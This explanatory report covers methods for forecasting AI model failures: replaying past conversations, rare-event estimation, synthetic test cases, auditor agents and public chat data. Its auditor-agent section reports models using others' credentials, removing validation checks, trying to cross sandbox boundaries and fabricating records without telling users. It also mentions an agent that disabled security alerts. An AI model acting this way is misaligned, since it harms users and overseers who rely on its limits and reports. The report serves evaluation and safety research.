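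Chance can't explain the difference for sexual content. If each rate comes from about 200,000 answers, the graders flagged roughly 75 answers in one set and 200 in the other, and the 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.0 to 3.5. For GPT-5.1 and hateful content, the counts are about 40 and 76, and the interval is 1.3 to 2.8. Both differences are among the larger ones in the table, and picking out large differences tends to exaggerate them.

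The conversations' different dates are a more serious alternative explanation. GPT-5.2's conversations, unlike GPT-5.1's, cover the Christmas and New Year holidays, when people may write more fiction and fewer work emails. OpenAI may also have changed the simulation between the two runs.

First messages could help separate these explanations, because no model has replied yet. If GPT-5.2 failed equally often on first messages from both periods, and the gap appeared only later in the conversations, the earlier replies would be the likely cause. A cleaner test would randomly assign users to the two models during the same weeks. Using more recent traffic helps if the cause is a seasonal change, but not if it is the earlier replies, because even yesterday's conversations contain the old model's replies.

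The choice of conversations mattered less for GPT-5.4, whose largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulation itself.

### Continuing from another model's replies

Experiments outside OpenAI have tested the influence of earlier replies more directly. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 490 scenarios in which a simulated user adds or changes requirements over several messages. In one, a beginner's Excel tracker grows into a system for a whole company, and the user finally asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. A model passes this scenario if its last answer rejects the timeline.

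The researchers took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. They gave one model the other's conversation and had it write only the last answer, much as in a deployment simulation. This switch turned 62.5% of failures into passes and 60.4% of passes into failures. When a model continued from one of its own earlier conversations, the result never changed.

These percentages don't show how much an average failure rate would change, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs with opposite results in deliberately difficult scenarios. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. In a comparison of 200 matched cases, models passed 32.5% of the time with a fixed history and 36.5% of the time in live exchanges with the simulated user.

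In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the user's messages the same and replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one improved the result, so a few replies can matter a great deal. The experiment leaves out any effect the replies have on what the user writes next, so it probably understates the difference between one model's conversations and another's.

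The quality of the borrowed replies also affects the scores. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which tested models on fixed histories written by GPT-5.5, suggests that good replies help the next model by restating requirements that are easy to forget, while a weaker history may help little or mislead it. A candidate usually inherits conversations from a less capable model, so a replay may make it look worse than it will be in live use. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call tools in conversation, warns of the opposite error. It uses correct reference replies as the history, and a model could imitate them and score too well in later turns.

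### Drift from week to week

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared what people ask across time periods and places, using the first messages of English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. Its main similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means two sets of messages are more alike. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later periods but only 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. If other services are similar, a launch in a new country could make a test set outdated faster than several months of ordinary use.

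Seegmiller and Preum also found that models trained on older messages did worse on newer ones. They fine-tuned small models for the study, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much worse a model like GPT-5.4 would do.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tracked weekly failure rates while the same model was in service. The median variation during one model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. However, in the quarter of cases with the largest variation, the change between models was larger.

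This doesn't prove that users changed their behaviour from week to week, because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during the same period, which could also have changed the failure rates. Chance adds to the weekly variation as well. If the weekly rates come from the samples described earlier, GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, so its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance. The researchers left out weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

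For their forecasts, they drew prefixes from a long period, which covers more kinds of conversation and is less sensitive to the season. They now think the most recent traffic may have been a better choice. For example, the GPT-5.4 forecast used GPT-5.2 conversations up to 31 January 2026, but GPT-5.4 came out in early March, so the forecast missed more than a month of newer traffic.

Using a shorter period makes the estimated failure rate less precise if the service is small. Suppose a developer can replay 200,000 conversations from the past eight weeks or 25,000 from the past week. At a failure rate of 40 per 100,000, the eight weeks contain about 80 failures and the last week about 10, so the standard error rises from 11% to 32% of the rate. The recent sample is worth this loss of precision if the eight-week average is half the current rate, but not if the two differ by a tenth. A service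 as large as ChatGPT can keep its sample large by drawing more conversations per day. It still has to avoid an unusual week, since conversations from a school holiday would be a poor guide to the exam season.

### Can a model tell that another model wrote the earlier replies?

If a candidate model recognises that it didn't write the replies in its prefix, it may suspect a test or follow those replies less closely. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which the tested model gave the same answer across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, as if the model had written it, either as part of its reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply.

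The researchers checked whether the model returned to its usual preference, then asked it whether anyone had inserted text into its side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had written. Complete earlier replies, which most resemble the prefixes in a replay, were the hardest to recognise. Yet in 28% of those cases, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted reply. The results also depended on how the researchers asked, and with the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

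In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced replies in ordinary conversations from two public collections and tested 14 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers simply had the models continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

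Some of this ability comes from superficial cues. The test software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags changed its verdicts. Some models were also more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded.

Writing style also affects how often a model recognises inserted text. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it. A candidate's predecessor usually comes from the same company and may write in a similar style, so its replies may be harder to recognise than these insertions. The developer can check by asking the candidate the same question about a sample of its prefixes, mixed with conversations that it did write.

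The silent return to usual behaviour is the harder problem for a forecast. Suppose the old model has played an abusive character for four replies, and the candidate drops the character in the fifth. The grader finds no harassment. In live use, the candidate might have refused the role from the start, or accepted it and kept it up for twenty replies. The replay can't show which would have happened.

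### A routine for refreshing the set

A developer who wants both a forecast and a fair comparison between models needs two sets of conversations. One is a new sample for the forecast. The other is a frozen set, which stays the same from release to release. OpenAI recommends a fixed set of production conversations for comparisons because users, tasks and settings otherwise change along with the model. The steps would be:

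1. Before each release, draw a random sample from the most recent traffic. Draw another after a change to the tools, the standing instructions or the product, even if the model stays the same.
2. Keep one older sample as the frozen set, with a record of its dates, model, tools and instructions.
3. Run the old model and the candidate on both sets, using the same simulation and graders for all four runs.
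4. After release, draw a sample from the new model's own traffic and run both models on that too.
5. Retire conversations that have entered training data.

Step 3 separates a change in the model from a change in traffic. In this invented example, the figures are failures per 100,000 turns:

| | Frozen set | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 60 |
| Candidate model | 30 | 45 |

Each column compares the models on the same conversations. The candidate fails 25% less often in both columns, so it is an improvement. The rows show that both models fail 50% more often on the new sample than on the old one, so the traffic now contains more occasions to fail. The forecast for the candidate is 45 because the new sample is closer to what it will encounter.

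If the developer compared the old model's result on the frozen set with the candidate's result on the new sample, they would see a rise from 40 to 45 and wrongly conclude that the candidate was worse. If they used only the frozen set, they would correctly see an improvement but forecast 30 instead of 45.

The second column also helps distinguish a real difference from chance. If each set has 200,000 conversations, the old model fails 80 times on the frozen set and the candidate fails 60 times, a difference that could easily be luck. Across both sets the totals are 200 and 150, a difference that is much harder to explain by luck.

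For GPT-5.2 and sexual content, three of the four numbers are available. In GPT-5.1's conversations, the simulated rate was 56.2 for GPT-5.1 and 37.8 for GPT-5.2. In GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 100.3 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.1's rate is missing. If it were 150, GPT-5.2 would be better on both sets, and the change in traffic would explain why the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. If it were 60, GPT-5.2 would be better on the older conversations and worse on the newer ones, so no single figure could describe the change in the model.

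The developer needs to test changes to standing instructions separately, and can do so by replaying the same conversations with the same model under the old and new instructions and comparing the failure rates. Such tests could show how much of OpenAI's weekly variation came from its own updates.

Before a model's release, even the newest sample contains only conversations with earlier models. A limited trial can provide some conversations with the candidate model, as staff use of GPT-5.6 Sol did for OpenAI's coding forecast. Trial volunteers may not resemble ordinary users, so the developer should report their results separately.

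A conversation has to leave the frozen set once the developer has trained on it, on a close copy, or on an example written from it, because the model may have learned the right answer to that conversation without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI can easily end up training on its test conversations, because its ChatGPT samples come from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

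Retiring only those conversations can distort the set, because developers tend to train on failures. Suppose the old model fails 80 times in a frozen set of 200,000, and the training team takes 60 of those conversations. Without them, the old model's failure rate on the remaining set falls from 40 to 10 per 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. To prevent this, the developer can split the sample at random before anyone looks at the results and let the training team use only one half. If training material has already come from the whole set, it is safer to retire the set, freeze a new one, and run both the old and new models on it to continue the comparison.

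## Which failures still need synthetic cases

A replay can reveal a failure only if the sample contains a conversation that triggers it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million has about a 9.5% chance of containing one, and a developer would need about 30 million conversations to raise that to 95%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day.

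Past traffic, however large the sample, also lacks requests that depend on abilities or tools users haven't had yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When staff had limited access to it, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Synthetic cases can therefore miss the same failures as past traffic unless someone writes new ones for the new ability.

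Testers can write synthetic cases for a dangerous capability before models have it. *PropensityBench*, a set of 5,874 scenarios, gives a model simulated tools that stand in for such capabilities and checks whether the model chooses to misuse them.

Other failures are too harmful to wait for. Nobody should have to learn from traffic that an agent will delete a hospital's records.

### Sampling risky contexts more heavily

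If a failure is rare but its typical context is known, a developer can oversample that context and then reweight the results, as Williams and colleagues suggest. The standard name is importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formula. In words,

incidence = average over the skewed sample of (share in traffic ÷ share in sample) × failure,

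where "failure" is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. The ratio in brackets is the weight of each turn.

In this invented example, a classifier flags 0.1% of traffic as risky, and the developer draws half of a 200,000-turn sample from the flagged traffic.

| Context | Share of traffic | Share of sample | Weight per turn | True failure rate | Failures expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
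| Risky | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |

The true incidence is 1.1 per million turns, so a uniform sample of 200,000 turns would have only about a 20% chance of containing a failure. The skewed sample contains about 100 failures. Multiplying that count by 0.002 and dividing by 200,000 gives an estimate of 1.0 per million, with a standard error of about 10%.

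Now suppose the developer wrongly believes that risky contexts make up 1% of traffic. Each risky turn gets a weight of 0.02, and the estimate becomes 10 per million. All 100 failures get the same wrong weight, so a larger sample won't correct the estimate. The standard error is still 10% because it doesn't account for the wrong weight.

The developer can calculate exact weights for turns drawn from stored conversations, but those weights reflect the old traffic. If the new model is better at chemistry and attracts five times as many risky chemistry questions, the weights for those questions are five times too low. Hand-written cases have no known share of traffic, so someone has to guess their weights, and any error in the guess carries over into the forecast.

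Even correct weights can make the estimate unreliable. In about one sample in 100, a failure will turn up in the ordinary half. It counts as much as 999 failures in the risky half and raises the estimate to about 11 per million. A single false alarm by the grader in the ordinary half would have the same effect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a working system of this kind, warns that highly variable weights reduce precision. Its rule of thumb is to correct for false alarms once their rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Here that would be one false alarm in 10 million answers, a rate far too low to measure by labelling answers by hand.

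The classifier's risk scores may also be unreliable. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the traffic into groups, sampling from every group, and using the scores only to choose within a group, which limits the effect of a bad score.

Importance sampling requires the developer to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton tested it on small models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It beat random sampling, but they point out that it will probably fail whenever a triggering input is hard to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over possible inputs often find no trigger for the rarest targets, so the estimate is zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence that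 the failure never happens.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A model that answers a dangerous request safely once may not do so every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

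Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues reweight answers instead of contexts. To make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, they compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its activity as it writes. They then weight each of this version's answers by how likely the original model was to write it.

Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. Together they count as 0.05, so the estimated failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

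The estimates could also depend heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. Brute-force sampling couldn't confirm a figure that low, but a tester who tried only the original wording would have had little reason to worry. A synthetic test of a severe failure therefore needs many wordings of each request.

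The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single messages and models that don't reason before answering. A newer technique, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), needs no unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers and uses more computation to continue those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. The paper describes rare-event analysis for language models as still at an early stage.

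*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior in steps, for models that outsiders can only query. If one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than a first threshold, and one in ten similar prompts that pass this threshold also passes a second, higher one, the probability of passing both is 1 in 100. Adding a few more steps makes it possible to estimate very small probabilities. The researchers used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long answers. But they created the prompts by converting random numbers into pieces of text, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

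### From the worst prompt in a test to the worst in deployment

A few prompts often account for most of the risk, and the worst of 100,000 prompts will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the worst prompts in a small sample to predict how bad the worst would be in a large one.

For each prompt, the method estimates the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line forecasts the scores of rarer prompts.

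Suppose, for example, we measure that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent shrinks in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore fail about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2.1%. A small error near the end of the sample grows as the line extends. If the second measurement had been half as large, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been only 0.6%.

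Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. A Claude model wrote the requests. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result in 86% of cases. Across the settings in which they predicted the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

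The average error in those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average.

In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues' estimates cover any answer that a judge model considers harmful. In a similar extrapolation, they used their estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. However, they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the larger group had another version in the smaller one. Predicting the worst result for a new kind of request would be harder.

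Jones and colleagues also assume that only the number of prompts changes between the test and deployment, not the kind. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase. A developer can use extrapolation to foresee that a known type of request will eventually succeed, but not to predict requests for an ability that no prompt in the sample uses.

### What a tester gains by inventing the case

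In real use, an OpenAI agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI explains that the agent had applied this instruction to monitoring notifications. One incident isn't enough to identify which detail mattered. A tester could recreate it in a simulated company and change one thing at a time, such as sending the alerts by email or having the user say "don't message my colleagues". If the agent disables the alerts in 30% of runs when they go through Slack and 2% when they go by email, the channel is part of the cause. Two real incidents would probably also differ in the user, the task and the code, so comparing them would give much weaker evidence about the cause.

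*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, varying 12 features of 11 test environments and measuring the effect on unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own ends, and six were not. The two groups explained about the same amount of the behaviour. Strategic features did not have more influence on more capable models, although there was some evidence that these models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. Ordinary traffic would rarely contain enough matching situations for such an analysis.

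A synthetic case can use an invented company with invented patients, passwords and bank accounts, so an agent can take harmful actions without hurting anyone. The tester can restore every file to its starting state and run the same case on the next model, without using a simulator to predict what a live service would have returned. Because the case contains no user's words, the tester can also share it with other laboratories and outside researchers. Publishing it carries a risk, since later models may train on it.

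### OpenAI's auditor agents

A fixed case tests only the situation its author imagined. In December 2026, OpenAI described auditor agents that search for failures by giving the tested model a task, watching what it does, then changing the task or its environment and trying again. OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power for the search.

OpenAI reports four kinds of failure. Models used other people's credentials to complete tasks, and removed validation checks that blocked their progress. They tried to cross the boundaries of a sandbox (a closed test environment) to recover lost data. They fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

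In all four failures, the agent faces an obstacle to finishing its task. An auditor can keep adjusting the obstacle, for example by deleting a file the agent needs and leaving a colleague's password where the agent can find it. In real traffic, those two conditions might occur together once in millions of tasks.

The search finds examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. If an auditor needs 2,000 attempts to get one fabricated record, that doesn't mean the failure occurs once in 2,000 conversations, because each attempt builds on the previous ones and no one knows how common any of them is in real traffic. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare ever to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. OpenAI has people or systems validate the findings, then turns those that expose a gap into fixed tests for comparing models. It also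 uses the failures to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

### A test with 904 scenarios

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) shows how much work goes into a broad set of synthetic cases. The researchers, from the company Prolific, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to sabotage. They wrote some scenarios by hand, using documented incidents and their red-teaming experience, and generated others with automated tools. People reviewed every generated scenario.

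In one scenario, a user presents a business plan with unsound finances and, when the model criticises the plan, claims to have experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism despite the user's claimed authority. In many scenarios, the test sends further messages only if the model shows signs of giving in, which saves money on models that hold firm from the start.

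To check realism, Petrova and Burden had 100 participants rate 100 sampled scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters per scenario. Plausibility averaged 3.86. The paper reports 4.10 for overall realism, but that figure also includes clarity, relevance and how well the scenario tests the intended behaviour, and a scenario can score well on those three without being realistic. Plausibility and naturalness alone average about 3.9, which is still fairly good for a set that includes deliberate attacks. The ratings measure what people find believable, but a model may detect other signs of a test.

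A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers. People also scored 50 of the conversations, and the judge chose the same category (pass, borderline or fail) as they did for 70% of them. Its reasons for a failure often differed from theirs, so its overall scores are more reliable than its explanations.

The models passed between 42.8% and 90.0% of the scenarios. Even the best model was weakest under adversarial attack. These figures compare models under pressure and aren't forecasts for ordinary use. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their scenarios may miss failures that emerge only in deployment, and they leave comparing the scores with real incidents to future work.

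### Would enough real traffic replace them?

Developers still need synthetic cases to test for severe failures and to test new abilities. Replaying and monitoring real conversations is mostly enough for common, minor failures, which eventually appear in a large service's conversations. But waiting for a severe failure to appear there means waiting until it has harmed someone, and a new ability has no past conversations to replay. A synthetic case gives weaker evidence if the model recognises it as artificial, but a developer who has seen an agent take a colleague's password in a test can still restrict the agent's access before release.

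Williams and colleagues, who developed deployment simulation, say that even a reweighted sample of old conversations would not be enough when a new ability creates risks that those conversations don't bring out. They recommend using their forecasts alongside traditional evaluations, and call for investment in other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

| Question | Suitable cases | What the result can show |
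|---|---|---|
| Has a known failure returned? | Fixed synthetic cases and challenging prompts | Whether the new model does worse than the old one on the same cases |
| Is there a new failure in ordinary use? | A random sample of recent traffic, with an open-ended audit | Examples of failures that are common enough to appear in the sample |
| How often will a failure occur? | A random sample of recent traffic | A forecast of incidence |
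| Can a rare, severe failure happen? | Synthetic cases and auditor agents, plus risky traffic with known weights | That it can happen, and sometimes a rough rate |
| Is a new ability safe to release? | Synthetic environments, followed by a limited trial | Failures to fix before wider release |

### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to test a new agent that also answers ordinary chat questions. The prices here are invented.

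| Work | Quantity | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying 125,000 recent prefixes with the old and new models | 250,000 answers | $0.10 | $25,000 |
| Replaying extra prefixes from risky contexts with the new model | 50,000 answers | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Running 2,000 fixed synthetic cases ten times each | 20,000 runs | $0.50 | $10,000 |
| Searching with auditor agents | 10,000 attempts | $5 | $50,000 |
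| Checking findings and writing new cases | 100 hours | $100 | $10,000 |

The random sample will contain about 25 examples of a failure that occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns, so the standard error will be about 20% of the estimated rate. The risky sample will contain about 50 examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 risky turns. Running each synthetic case ten times gives an 89% chance of catching a failure that the case triggers one time in five.

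The auditors use $50,000, half the budget. Spending that money on replays with both models instead would triple the random sample to 375,000 prefixes. The standard error would fall from 20% to about 12%, but the chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would rise only from 1.2% to 3.7%. Moving the $25,000 for random replays to the auditors would pay for 5,000 more attempts, but the developer would have no forecast of ordinary failures.

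The division should depend on what the release changes. If the new model differs mainly in tone and has no new tools, the developer could move much of the auditors' share to replays, since a change in tone affects millions of ordinary answers. If the new model can make payments for the first time, the developer should first fund a simulated bank, because neither the old traffic nor the existing synthetic cases will contain a payment that could go wrong.

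## Testing without access to private conversations

A random sample of recent traffic gives the best forecast of how often a model will fail, but only the company that runs the service can draw one. That company also built the model and wants to release it. A university or a government institute can write synthetic cases and send them to a released model, but it can't replay last month's ChatGPT conversations. Rival companies can't either, so no developer can compare its model with a competitor's on the competitor's traffic.

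Outsiders can use conversations that people agreed to make public. OpenAI tested how well this works using WildChat (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024).

### What WildChat contains

Zhao and colleagues offered two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they first had to consent to having their conversations collected and published. From April 2023 to May 2024, the chatbots collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

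These users differed from typical ChatGPT customers. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China at the time, which may have made a free chatbot that required no account attractive there. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or similar help, and only 7% were about coding. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such collections, shows a cluster of people asking for prompts to paste into the image generator Midjourney.

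The conversations are also short, averaging 2.5 turns, and 59% have only one turn. The chatbots had no browser and could not run code or edit files, so WildChat contains nothing like a modern agent's work.

Anonymity seems to have encouraged some WildChat users to send messages that moderation tools flag. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public collection. If a model failed on 1% of flagged messages and on no others, it would fail on about 60 of every 100,000 messages in WildChat and 31 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A few users can also have a large influence on a dataset. One jailbreak prompt in WildChat, called Narotica, appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users.

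### Replaying WildChat with newer models

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new ones. They then compared the failure rates in the new replies with those they had measured in ChatGPT after each model's release.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. WildChat therefore gives a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare, even though its conversations are two to three years old.

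Replaying WildChat is less useful for choosing between similar models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. With three models, each category has three pairs to compare, so this is an average of about 1.9 correct predictions per category instead of 1.5.

An outsider who has the measured rates for a company's previous model may predict the new model's rates better by repeating them than by testing on WildChat. For GPT-5.4, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have given an average error of about 1.8× (a geometric mean over the 20 categories). WildChat is more useful when the company has published no rates, or when the outsider wants to know whether a new kind of failure has appeared.

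Part of WildChat's disadvantage may come from how it was sampled. OpenAI samples its private traffic by turn, but the WildChat test used only the end of each conversation, which gave long conversations less weight. An outsider can correct this by sampling WildChat by turn too.

### Two sets of figures

Sheahan and Carroll's companion post on the same work also includes o3 and GPT-5. They say some of their figures differ from the paper's because of these additional models. The post and the paper also summarise accuracy differently, so their figures are best kept separate.

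| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall accuracy | Average error of 2.44× | 95% of forecasts within about 11× |
| Comparing models | Right in 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

With a range of 11× in either direction, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that this error is only 1.86 times as large as when a model replays its own ChatGPT conversations, so even ideal prefixes would leave a lot of uncertainty.

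Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader made forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Outsiders also lack OpenAI's testing software. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat answers with the same full set of safety systems they used to measure production rates. Someone who sends WildChat prompts through the API would have to reproduce ChatGPT's standing instructions, tools and filters.

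### Failures tied to agents

Sheahan and Carroll considered six of the post's 19 categories most relevant to agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as errors in the others.

The 37× average seems to conflict with the finding that 95% of all forecasts were within 11×. Both can be true if a few forecasts missed by factors of a hundred or more and pulled up the average. In that case, 37× reflects the worst forecasts more than a typical one, but someone who relies on WildChat can't tell in advance which forecasts will be the worst.

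WildChat gave a good estimate of how often one of the six behaviours occurred for one model. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in WildChat conversations as it had in ChatGPT. The WildChat users had been talking to models without a browser, but their questions still triggered this behaviour in a model that had one.

The measured rates in this study come from ChatGPT, where agents do much less of the work than in Codex. WildChat would probably be even less useful for predicting how a coding agent behaves, since it has no tasks in which a model edits files for an hour.

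### Ranking models from four laboratories

Public prompts also let anyone give the same test to competing models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag answers containing any behaviour it judged misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their answers were flagged. They did not use OpenAI's categories because the companies have different rules about forbidden content.

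Sheahan and Carroll compared the result with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for synthetic audits. The Petri scores came from a graph in a January 2026 post by Jan Leike of Anthropic. Some points on the graph had no labels, so they inferred those models' names from the release dates.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × *D* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

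where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. Here *D* is 6, and the rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This would happen if one model was two places higher in one ranking than in the other and the two models it passed were each one place lower.

Such close agreement is surprising because the two tests have little in common. WildChat consists mostly of brief, ordinary requests, and 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting. Petri uses long, invented exchanges to test for deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious failures.

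Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. The WildChat test may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, an inexpensive test on everyday prompts would give some evidence about severe failures. The more cautious explanation is that common faults largely determine Petri's overall scores too, because a model that invents facts, agrees too readily or misjudges when to refuse will lose points in almost any scenario. Both tests would then measure general quality, and neither ranking would be much evidence about sabotage.

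The WildChat test is small enough to warrant some caution. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000 answers, so common failures must have determined the ranking. To check whether common failures also determined Petri's ranking, researchers could rank the models on only Petri's most severe findings and see whether the order changes.

The agreement could also arise because scores on both tests tended to improve over time. If every new model did better than the last on both, the correlation would be 1 even if the tests measured unrelated things. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative.

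Another worry is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to marking one's own homework. The judge didn't know which model had written an answer, but OpenAI trains its models on similar policies, so the judge may give higher scores to answers that follow them. When they repeated the grading with o3, the correlation with the first ranking was 0.971, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against such bias, because strong favouritism towards OpenAI's models would probably have made the two rankings differ. Using a judge from a third company would be a more direct check.

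Even a fair ranking wouldn't show how often the other companies' services fail. OpenAI checked WildChat only against its own traffic, and WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's older models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other labs' models.

### Newer public conversations

WildChat has grown since the version OpenAI used. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025 and has about 2.5 million conversations after filtering. The later data has large spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses, and much of this traffic apparently doesn't come from people chatting. The study therefore uses only data from before September 2024, which gives outside testers only a few more months of usable traffic than the version OpenAI used.

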